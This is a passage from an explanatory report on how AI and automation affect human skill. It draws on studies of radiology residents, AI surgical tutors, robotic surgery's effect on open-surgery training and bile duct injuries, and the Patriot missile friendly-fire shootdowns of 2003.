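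In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues studied eight radiology residents, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays from 0 to 3 in each of six lung regions. They scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on display. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's scores 70% of the time.

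Agreement among the eight residents, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with it always on. Their scores also moved significantly closer to those of an expert panel, which is better evidence of skill than agreement alone, because people who copy the same machine will agree even when it is wrong. Easier images don't explain the improvement, since the experts had made slightly larger errors on the two sets that the residents scored with AI.

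The study also looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. Experts had judged an error of up to 2 points acceptable on the 0-to-18 total score. As the AI's error rose from 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew about as fast. Once the AI was off by more than 3 points, the residents' errors levelled off at a little under 3 points on average. The residents seem to have caught the AI's large mistakes but accepted many of the moderate ones.

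Rejecting bad AI suggestions shows resistance to automation bias, though Savardi and colleagues call it resilience to deskilling. A resident can reject a bad suggestion and still be losing, or failing to gain, the ability to score an X-ray alone. The study reports no later test without AI.

### A diagnostic cue taken from an AI

People can also learn from an AI without working alongside it. Most of the skin cancer research by Tschandl and colleagues concerned assisted diagnosis, but one experiment used the AI to develop teaching material. Heat maps showed which parts of each image had most influenced the AI's diagnosis. For pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun exposure, the AI relied unusually heavily on the skin around the spot. That skin often shows sun damage, which people tend to overlook when they concentrate on the spot. The researchers taught medical students to look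 for this damage, and the students became better at diagnosing the condition.

This is a clear example of upskilling because the students were using what they had learned rather than the AI's advice. It concerns only one cue for one condition, though, and people had to interpret the heat map, recognize that the cue made medical sense and turn it into a lesson.

That step matters because an AI can also rely on accidental features of its training images, a weakness that Sánchez mentions. For example, if rulers appeared more often in photographs of cancers, an AI might treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, and students who copied the AI would be mis-skilled.

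### An AI tutor for simulated brain surgery

The strongest experiments on AI as a teacher come from a neurosurgical simulation centre at McGill University. In three trials, researchers randomly assigned medical students to different kinds of teaching and then tested them without help. The students removed virtual brain tumours with a suction instrument in one hand and forceps in the other, while trying to avoid bleeding and damage to healthy tissue. They practised a five-minute operation several times, then performed a longer, more realistic one.

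An AI system scored every operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). The table shows how far students taught by an AI tutor were ahead of students taught by a person. Negative numbers mean they were behind.

| Trial | Human teaching | Difference in fifth practice operation | Difference in realistic operation, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 70 students | Remote instructor | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2024, 97 students | Instructor in the room | 0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) |
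| 2025, 87 students | Instructor reading out the AI's words | −0.23 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| 2025, same trial | Instructor using the AI's data freely | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The first trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), compared three groups of students. After each practice operation, an AI tutor told the first group which of four measures, such as the force on the forceps, fell short of an expert's, and showed them videos. A surgical resident, watching remotely because of the pandemic, gave the second group feedback from a script. The third group received no feedback.

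The AI tutor's lead in this trial comes partly from the scoring. The four measures it taught were among the 16 that the scoring system used, and the human instructors did not know what those measures were. Surgeons who rated videos of the realistic operation without knowing who had taught each student found much smaller differences. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI-taught students 4.63, the instructor's students 4.40 and the untaught students 3.86, and none of these differences was statistically significant. According to the trial report, either scoring method could favour one group.

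*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) reports the second trial. The AI tutor spoke during the operation whenever a student made an error that lasted more than a second, and it showed clips of the errors afterwards. One comparison group had an instructor in the room, and another received only its scores after each attempt.

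In the fifth practice operation, while the tutor was still speaking, students who had it were 0.27 points ahead of those who received only scores. In the realistic operation, without the tutor, their lead was 0.11 points and no longer statistically significant. The guidance hypothesis predicts this pattern. But the realistic operation was also harder, and students' scores may have varied too much for a trial of this size to detect a real difference.

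In the data from Yilmaz and colleagues, the correlation between the AI's score and the surgeons' ratings was 0.22, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. This is evidence against their suggestion that the two might be interchangeable. The surgeons also agreed poorly with each other on exact ratings. A student who improves on one measure may therefore not have improved on the other.

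*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a human instructor could make better use of the AI's information than the AI tutor could. One group heard the AI tutor. A second had an instructor who read out the AI's exact words when the AI detected an error, and a third had an instructor who saw the same alerts but could explain the problem however they chose.

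The third group did best in the realistic operation, scoring −0.14, compared with −0.35 for the AI's students and −0.32 for those who heard the AI's words from a person. This suggests that tailored explanation helped and that a human voice alone did not. However, a single resident taught the whole third group, and two other residents taught the second. Like the study of six endoscopists, the trial therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the talent of the person who used it. The third group also did not score significantly higher overall in a sixth practice operation without feedback, although its students did better on bleeding and injury risk.

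None of these trials shows that the learning lasts. The second and third each took place in a single 90-minute session, so the test came minutes after the teaching, and the first did not report a delayed test. A student may do well on an immediate test because the instructions are still fresh in her mind.

Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) are equally cautious in their review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, which pooled four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring improved surgeons' ratings by 0.20 points on the seven-point scale but did not significantly change the AI's score. They rate the certainty of the improvement as low, partly because it depended on one study with a high risk of bias, and they do not recommend replacing human instructors.

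### What the tutor taught by accident

Training with the AI tutor from the first trial also changed aspects of students' performance that were outside its curriculum. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) compared the trial's recordings of the AI's students and the untaught group with those of 14 neurosurgeons. They analysed 180 measures of each operation, and 52 measures outside the curriculum changed significantly among the AI's students but not in the untaught group. They did not correct for the number of tests, so a few of these changes are probably due to chance, but 52 is far more than expected by chance alone.

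By the end of training, the students taught by the AI did less damage to healthy tissue, while the untaught students did more than they had at the start. But the AI-taught students also moved their dominant hand and removed the tumour more slowly than the untaught students, which took them further from the surgeons' standard. The AI's instructions included controlling the acceleration of the other hand but nothing about the dominant one.

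This resembles mis-skilling, although the tutor's advice was incomplete rather than wrong. A surgical teacher may want beginners to be slow and safe, and the surgeons who rated the videos thought the AI's students moved more economically than the untaught ones. But an automated tutor will not detect a bad habit in anything it doesn't measure, whereas a human teacher might have told the students that they could now speed up.

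### The case for never-skilling

The argument that AI will stop people from learning rests mainly on theory and on experiments outside medicine. Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts may not notice their own decline when an AI keeps their results good, and that a trainee who performs well with an assistant may likewise think she has learned the task. The trainee is arguably worse off, because the expert can at least remember how well she used to work alone.

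Her teachers may not notice either, since a good aid can hide differences in skill. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study by Biscaglia and colleagues in which trainees using computer-aided detection had an adenoma detection rate of 38%, compared with 40% for experts.

The problem would also be hard to correct later. According to earlier research cited by Altal and colleagues, trainees' miss rate for adenomas falls below 25% only after about 450 colonoscopies, and their ADRs improve little once formal training ends. If software spotted most adenomas during those first few hundred colonoscopies, a trainee might not learn to spot them later. Trainees in robotic surgery may face a similar problem with open operations. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* also argues that over-reliance could be especially harmful early in a career, but it is an expert opinion article, the lowest grade of medical evidence.

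Two papers from 2026 provide experimental evidence, though neither is about clinicians. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had used an AI assistant on problems such as mathematical reasoning gave up more readily and did worse when they had to work without it. Giving up sooner is more a loss of effort than of knowledge, which may also be true of the decline among the Polish endoscopists. It could still lead to a loss of skill, because learners who stop trying get less practice.

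The experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* is closer to professional training. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those randomly assigned an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. Some who used the assistant still learned well, mostly those who asked it to explain things or kept working through the problem themselves. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who learned well may have been more capable or motivated to begin with.

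These experiments are better designed than the study of six endoscopists, because they assigned many people at random and then tested them without the AI. But they were short, and a chatbot that writes a whole solution takes over much more of the task than software that draws a box around a polyp. The results therefore apply most directly to doctors who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis.

### Conditions that recur when people learn

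Most of the people who did better after contact with AI had received feedback on their own performance, and this condition has the best support. In the first McGill trial, students who practised without feedback scored −0.53 at the start and −0.56 at the end, while those taught by the AI rose from −0.57 to 0.14. A small study of breast ultrasound, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, had a similar result. Twelve residents learned to grade the images alone, with computer assistance or from an expert, and the groups later averaged 38, 52 and 54 respectively. Both studies support feedback or guidance over solitary practice, but neither shows that AI is better than a good teacher.

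General research on learning strongly supports making an attempt before seeing the answer, but research on medical AI provides much less support. The AI tutor in the first McGill trial allowed for such an attempt by giving its feedback after each operation. The residents in the study by Savardi and colleagues said they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own view, though people's preferences are a poor guide to how they learn best. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form a hypothesis before they consult an AI, but presents this as a proposal whose effect nobody has demonstrated. The three endoscopists trained with CADe are a possible counterexample, because the software marked polyps while they were still searching.

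Learners also need a correct answer to compare with their own. A simulator can measure how much healthy tissue a student has removed, and a laboratory can tell an endoscopist whether a growth was an adenoma. An AI's opinion can replace such checks only if it is usually right. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies in which medical students trained with AI to read X-rays. Those looking for hip fractures improved significantly, while those reading chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The review attributes the difference partly to the chest AI's lower accuracy, which is plausible, but the hip students also practised on 100 cases and the chest students on only 15.

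Unaided practice is the most common recommendation but has the least direct support. The endoscopists trained with CADe may have done well partly because they went on to perform 1,000 examinations without it, but the conventionally trained doctors also performed 1,000 without it. In the earlier Polish study, regular work without AI did not clearly protect the experienced doctors. Working without AI gives a person the chance to make mistakes, but an endoscopist who misses a polyp usually cannot know it was there.

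## Robotic surgery and the loss of open-surgery practice

Surgeons who use robots can lose practice even though they still make the decisions. In open surgery, a surgeon makes a cut large enough for her hands and works directly on the organ. In laparoscopic surgery, she makes several small cuts and operates through them with a camera and long instruments. The instruments pivot where they enter the body, so moving her hand left moves the tip right. In robot-assisted surgery, the cuts are also small, but mechanical arms hold the camera and instruments, and she steers them from a console about 15 feet away. Surgeons call the last two methods minimally invasive.

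The surgical robots in ordinary use mostly follow the surgeon's hands, so their use shows what happens when a tool replaces one skill with another, rather than when a machine makes decisions. A robot that gives no advice can't cause automation bias, but it can still deprive experienced surgeons of practice in open surgery and stop trainees from learning it at all. Research robots can already do some of the work by themselves, and one at Johns Hopkins University learned to handle a needle, lift tissue and suture as skilfully as human doctors, according to Today's Medical Developments.

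### The decline in open operations

US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, according to market research quoted by UC Santa Barbara. Robotic surgery has since become the usual method for some operations. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* covers 14,313 groin hernia repairs in one health system, where the share done robotically rose from 8.7% in 2017 to 66.0% in 2024.

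The paper's figures show that the robot replaced both laparoscopy and open surgery, although the paper concludes that it replaced only laparoscopy. The laparoscopic share fell from 28.1% to less than 5%, and the open share fell from 63.2% to 29.2%. Of the 57 percentage points that the robot gained, 34 came from open surgery. *Robotic and laparoscopic abdominoperineal resections for anal cancer may improve outcomes* covers operations to remove the rectum and anus. In those operations, the robotic share rose from 13.2% in 2010–2016 to 33.3% in 2017–2022, and nearly all of that gain came from open surgery, whose share fell from 66.9% to 48.2%.

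Trainees also get less practice at open surgery. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* (Ruhotina, Cai and Burns, 2026) analysed the national logs in which US residents (doctors in specialist training) record their operations. The logs cover 9,065 residents who graduated between 2018 and 2024. The table gives the average numbers per graduate of hysterectomies (removals of the womb) and of robotic operations of any kind.

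| Operation | 2018 graduates | 2024 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Open abdominal hysterectomy | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| Vaginal hysterectomy | 23.9 | 19.0 |
| Laparoscopic hysterectomy, including robotic | 49.7 | 69.8 |
| All hysterectomies | 116.1 | 116.3 |
| All robotic operations | 33.6 | 49.0 |

Residents still did as many hysterectomies as before, so the fall in open ones reflects a change of method. Robotic hysterectomies are logged as laparoscopic, so the logs can't show how much of the change is due to robots.

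A resident who logged 25 open hysterectomies was average in 2024 but would have been in the bottom tenth in 2018. The accreditation body recently raised its minimum from 15 to 20, and more than 30% of 2024 graduates would have fallen short of the new minimum. But Ruhotina and colleagues point out that nobody has validated these minimums as a measure of competence. The logs show that residents are getting less practice, from which we can only infer a loss of skill.

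The logs may also overstate how much practice residents get, because residents judge for themselves whether they did enough to claim an operation. *General Surgery Trainee Cases Over Time* found that trainees' total number of operations stayed roughly steady over about a decade, but the share involving two trainees rose from 19.6% to 26.8%.

### The trainee at the second console

Matthew Beane, a researcher at UC Santa Barbara, studied how much of a robotic operation trainees perform. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he observed open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals for two years, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others. In *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators*, he gives the total observed as 94 operations and 478 hours.

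An open operation usually needs two people, so the surgeon relies on the resident's help. The resident prepares the patient, often makes the first cut, holds tissue aside and suctions blood, and closes the wound after the senior surgeon leaves. She takes over more of the operation as she improves. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all four of its arms, which makes the resident's help optional. If there is a second console, she usually watches from it.

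The senior surgeon could hand over the controls, but a resident is slower, and more time under anaesthesia adds to the patient's risk. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) gives the example of a resident who will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour prostate operation. If she makes a mistake, the senior surgeon can take back control by tapping a screen. This protects the patient, but it also stops the resident from learning to recover from her own mistakes, which Beane considers one of the most important skills for a trainee.

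Beane estimated that about one resident in five at leading hospitals became good at robotic surgery, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. Those who succeeded did so in ways that their training programmes did not intend:

- Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, at the expense of general training.
- Some rehearsed alone on simulators and with videos. One resident watched a one-hour recording about 200 times. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening to use it.
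- Some found patients to operate on with little supervision, often against hospital policy. They worked for surgeons who were running several operations at once, or moved to hospitals whose senior surgeons knew less about robots than they did.

These methods have drawbacks for patients and for the profession. A resident who struggles without supervision may harm the patient, and one who specialises early may not know what to do when she has to switch to open surgery. *Shadow Learning* also reports that the profession ended up with too few experts to meet demand. Even residents who followed the rules could do badly, because programmes added robotic surgery to the curriculum without adding enough time. Beane found that residents often mastered neither robotic nor open surgery.

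Beane's work is good evidence of how the robot displaces trainees, because he watched both open and robotic surgery. It is weaker evidence of how much skill they lack, because he relied on observation and interviews rather than tests, and senior surgeons chose which trainees counted as high performers. He began the research in 2013, and training programmes may have improved since.

Newer studies suggest that trainees' access is still limited. In *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons*, an international survey in urology, respondents most often said that novices could train on 20–30% of their hospital's robotic cancer operations and 10–20% of its other robotic operations. *Trends in Urology Resident Surgical Autonomy* (2025) found that final-year residents' autonomy declined between 2010 and 2021 and was lowest in cancer surgery. The study estimated autonomy from the residents'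 own logs and does not show that robots caused the decline.

Beane acknowledges that a survey of 50 randomised trials found similar outcomes for robotic and other surgery. One might expect robotic surgery to have worse outcomes if new surgeons were badly unprepared. Beane suggests that experienced surgeons' good results may offset those of beginners, or that new surgeons may be learning on their first patients. The average outcomes are consistent with either explanation, but also with the training being good enough.

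### When the surgeon has to open the patient

Robotic surgeons still need open-surgery skills because they sometimes have to abandon the robot partway through an operation, which is called conversion. Beane writes that robot failure is almost never the cause. More often, the surgeon has nicked a vein or cut into a tumour, and has to undock the robot quickly and repair the damage by hand. Surgeons may also decide to convert when there is no emergency, for instance because scar tissue hides the anatomy.

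How often surgeons convert to open surgery depends on the operation. Abou Assali, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy*, found that surgeons converted 0.58% of planned robotic gallbladder removals and 1.22% of laparoscopic ones. In *Minimally invasive converted to open versus upfront open surgeries for rectal cancer*, the rate was 6.6%. Argento, Rendina and Maurizi (2026), in *Complex Thoracic Resections in the Minimally Invasive Era*, a review of chest surgery, cite rates of 3.6% for removing a lobe of the lung robotically, 12.9% for the same operation with hand-held instruments, and about 32% for removing a whole lung by minimally invasive surgery.

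By these figures, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would convert to open surgery about once every ten months with laparoscopy, but only once every 21 months with the robot. As in Bainbridge's automated plants, a better system gives people less practice at taking over from it. Patients may still be safer overall, as airline passengers are, because fewer of them need a conversion.

Studies of outcomes in converted patients seem to disagree, partly because they use different comparisons. The rectal cancer study compared converted patients with similar patients who had planned open surgery, and found no significant difference in complications (48.8% and 42.8%) or deaths. But *Influencing factors and results of conversions in minimally invasive liver surgery*, which covers 1,209 minimally invasive operations, found more complications in converted patients. These patients were probably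 harder cases to begin with, so this doesn't show that the conversions were done badly.

*An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion* cites an earlier study in which patients did worse when surgeons converted to open surgery in reaction to a problem than when they converted to prevent one. Emergency conversions also require the most fluent open-surgery skills, because the surgeon may have to stop heavy bleeding at once.

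There is little evidence on whether surgeons with less open experience get worse results when they convert to open surgery. Argento and colleagues point out that the reassuring results come almost entirely from hospitals with a lot of open expertise, where the surgeons who convert are also good at open surgery. These results may not hold for a generation trained mainly on minimally invasive methods. They call this a credible and foreseeable risk, but say the evidence does not demonstrate a decline in competence.

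The limited evidence on competence comes mostly from asking surgeons how confident they feel. *Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons* cites an Irish survey in which trainees' confidence in performing abdominal and vaginal hysterectomies fell significantly between 2014 and 2021. Confidence may be a poor guide to surgeons' skill, as it was to how well pilots flew by hand.

### Whether skill carries over between methods

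Argento and colleagues found no established evidence that extensive minimally invasive practice, with a camera and long instruments, prepares a surgeon to manage an open chest in an emergency. Open and minimally invasive operations involve the same anatomy and many of the same decisions, but they differ in how the surgeon moves, what she can feel and how she deals with complications. The fall in open operations would matter less if minimally invasive practice also kept up open skill.

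Laparoscopic skill doesn't reliably predict robotic skill either. *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery* compared the robotic skill ratings of surgeons who did at least 200 laparoscopic operations a year with those of surgeons who did fewer. The higher-volume surgeons scored better in urology (26.5 against 24.8) but worse in general surgery (23.8 against 24.6). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the study was small and could have missed a real link.

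Robotic surgery also requires skills that open surgery doesn't. In open surgery, a surgeon can feel how firm the tissue is and how hard she is pulling, but at the robot's console she has to judge much of this by sight. The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, makes its controls vibrate when instruments collide or move too fast, but these warnings can't replace the feel of tissue.

The surgeon also can't see the patient's body or the outside of the robot for most of the operation. If an arm presses on the patient's head, she won't know unless someone tells her. Beane argues that surgeons therefore have to learn to understand the operation through other people. Some residents asked experienced scrub technicians, who hand over the instruments and see the whole procedure, for advice they would once have sought from the senior surgeon. This reskilling resembles a pilot's need to learn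 what the automation is doing.

### Bile duct injuries in robotic gallbladder removal

The clearest warning about switching methods comes from gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations. Surgeons already had a safe minimally invasive method, laparoscopy. The most feared complication of gallbladder removal is damage to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, and a severe injury requires another major operation.

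In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023) used the records of just over a million patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They counted bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair within a year.

| Comparison | Robotic | Laparoscopic | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
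| All patients, adjusted for recorded differences | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.16 (2.57 to 3.75) |
| Hospitals that did the most robotic surgery | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.46 (1.81 to 3.11) |
| Hospitals that did the least robotic surgery | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.72 (1.15 to 8.29) |
| Adjusted using regional uptake of the robot | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.88 (1.14 to 2.63) |

Overall complication rates were about the same for both methods. The dispute is over whether the robot caused the extra injuries or surgeons chose it for more difficult patients. The analysis in the last row of the table was meant to settle this. It used the fact that a patient was more likely to have robotic surgery if surgeons in her region had used it often the year before. If regional use affects injuries only through the choice of method, this is similar to assigning the method by lottery. The gap fell from 0.49 to 0.20 percentage points in this analysis,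 which suggests that differences between patients explain only part of the original gap.

Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the same objection in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* by dividing Medicare patients into three groups by predicted risk of complications. Bile duct injuries were about three times as common with the robot as with laparoscopy in every group. Low-risk patients were injured more often with the robot (0.47%) than high-risk patients were with laparoscopy (0.33%).

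The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks. The relative risks were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, and their confidence intervals were almost the same as the one for all patients together. Separate estimates from smaller groups should vary more and have wider intervals, so the statistical model probably assumed the same relative risk for everyone. The risk score also predicted complications and readmissions in general. Medicare's records don't show how inflamed a gallbladder was, and inflammation has a large effect on the risk of injuring the duct.

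Another objection is that the records don't show which operations surgeons converted to open surgery. If they list a converted operation as open, an injury that forced a conversion would be missing from the laparoscopic figures. This probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose surgeons convert 5% of laparoscopic operations and 2.5% of robotic ones. The two methods would then be equally risky only if about 20% of converted patients had a bile duct injury, or 8% using the smaller gap. Kalata and colleagues found a rate of 2.9% among all open operations.

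Abou Assali and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding no bile duct injuries in 23,684 robotic operations and 15 in 93,087 laparoscopic ones. The data came from Intuitive Surgical, the company that makes the da Vinci surgical robot, and the research team included its staff. Hospitals chose whether to contribute data.

The laparoscopic injury rate in this database was about 0.02%, a tenth of the rate in the Medicare studies. The patients were much younger, averaging about 50, but the database may also have missed injuries discovered after patients went home. Even if the counts are complete, they are small. If the two methods were equally safe, there would be about a 3% chance of all 15 injuries falling in the laparoscopic group.

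Other recent results favour the robot more than the Medicare studies do. Mukadam, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, cite series of 4,000 to 5,000 robotic operations, mostly by experienced surgeons, with injury rates of 0.1% or less. They also cite a pooled analysis of more than a million urgent operations that found no significant difference. But they conclude that the evidence doesn't support replacing laparoscopy in routine cases.

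Inexperience with the robot could reconcile many of these results. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the injury rate of laparoscopy. Of the 4,443 surgeons they studied, 87% had done fewer than ten. A surgeon doing 35 a year would take nine to 13 years to reach the target. The estimate is rough because it depends on the few surgeons who did very many operations, and they may have been better from the start.

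If inexperience is the main cause, the harm came from surgeons learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. Surgeons who were good at one method became beginners at another, and some chose to practise on gallbladder removal because they knew the operation well. The long learning curve also suggests that knowing the anatomy and the steps isn't enough, and that much of a surgeon's skill is specific to the instruments she learned with.

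### Remedies

A second console should let a resident operate while the senior surgeon stands ready to take over, much as an instructor does in an aircraft with dual controls. But according to InsideHook, Beane never saw a senior surgeon give a resident simultaneous control.

Training programmes can try to make senior surgeons more willing to let residents operate. Stanford Medicine's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) describes a programme in which residents must meet a set of requirements before they sit at the console, partly so that senior surgeons feel comfortable entrusting more of the operation to them. Surgeons' reluctance is the right obstacle to address, but the programme will help only if residents then get more time at the controls.

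Simulators let residents practise without risk to patients. Argento and colleagues cite a randomised study in which residents who trained on realistic 3D-printed lungs improved more in technical skill and knowledge of anatomy than those who used ordinary box trainers. As with the AI tutor for simulated brain surgery, better scores in training don't show that the skill lasts or carries over to patients. Some senior surgeons told Beane that the robotic simulators included too few of the ways an operation can go wrong. When he last checked, most hospitals required only about four hours of simulator practice a year.

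Simulators for open lung surgery are scarce. *Assessment of Surgeon Performance of Advanced Open Surgical Skills* describes a curriculum that breaks open surgery into small skills. Ruhotina and colleagues suggest standard courses in open and vaginal surgery, like the existing ones for laparoscopy. They are wary of simply raising the required number of open operations, which could put pressure on residents and programmes without making anyone more competent.

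Raising the minimum also creates an ethical problem that airlines mostly avoid. A pilot can fly a routine approach by hand with little risk to the passengers, but a surgeon can't give a patient a larger wound than necessary so that a resident can practise. Residents have to practise on patients who need open surgery anyway, and these are increasingly the most difficult cases, which senior surgeons are least likely to hand over.

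Argento and colleagues therefore propose sending trainees to hospitals that still do a lot of open surgery, and using cadavers to practise operations that have become rare. They also want surgical teams to rehearse emergency conversions to open surgery, with the incision planned and the open instruments in the room. Examiners would test readiness to convert before certifying anyone in minimally invasive surgery. These measures are plausible and some are cheap, but the review says researchers still need to test whether they work.

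## Patriot missile crews and experiments on lethal decisions

There is little direct evidence about weapon supervisors. Most of it comes from inquiries into a few shootdowns, a psychologist's account of his decades with one missile system, and experiments in which cadets and civilians made simulated targeting decisions. The inquiries found that crews trusted machines they should have doubted and, in one case, misread correct information from a machine. They can't establish whether the crews had lost skill, because no one had tested the same people earlier.

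### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing allows the shot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the army came to rely on the automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested the automatic mode was too "brittle"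 to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step. According to Hawley, the army came home overconfident in the system, then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. He warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

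### The British Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown of the 2003 Iraq war. On 22 March, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

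The crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report. But the British inquiry found that much had gone wrong before the crew had to decide:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met them.
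- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen didn't know about it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and so knew little about what else was in the air.
- The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

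Training was the factor most closely related to skill. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew lacked the skill to judge when to doubt the symbol on the screen a little longer. That judgment is hard to teach, because a crew that waits may be killed if the missile is real. Even a more skilled crew would have had no IFF reply and little information about other aircraft, so it is unclear how much better it would have done.

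### The US Navy F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. Near its supposed target, the interceptor began searching with its own seeker. It found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

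The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, much as the crew of Asiana 214 misunderstood their autothrottle. The standby procedure made this mistake more dangerous because, under it, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

Investigators and Hawley disagree about how much to blame individuals. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An army board recommended reprimanding the director because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

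### A rare error and a frequent one

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but a short public summary calls the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths.

Patriot therefore engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one target in five was a friend. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 of them. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a tiny rate of misidentification made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets. An operator who knew that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile could easily, but wrongly, conclude that a missile on the screen was almost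 certainly real.

The board identified three shortfalls. First, the encrypted form of IFF (identification friend or foe) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Third, the army's procedures for operating Patriot were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

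The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That helps only if operators can tell when the software is wrong, and neither the board's summary nor the British one reports a test of whether they could.

### The expertise a supervisor needs

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to an Army Research Laboratory review, which Hawley worked on.

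Like Bainbridge, Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while nothing happens. He also argues that more automation does not reduce the expertise operators need. To intervene sensibly, they have to understand how the software reaches its decisions, and an automated system is usually more complex than the one it replaced.

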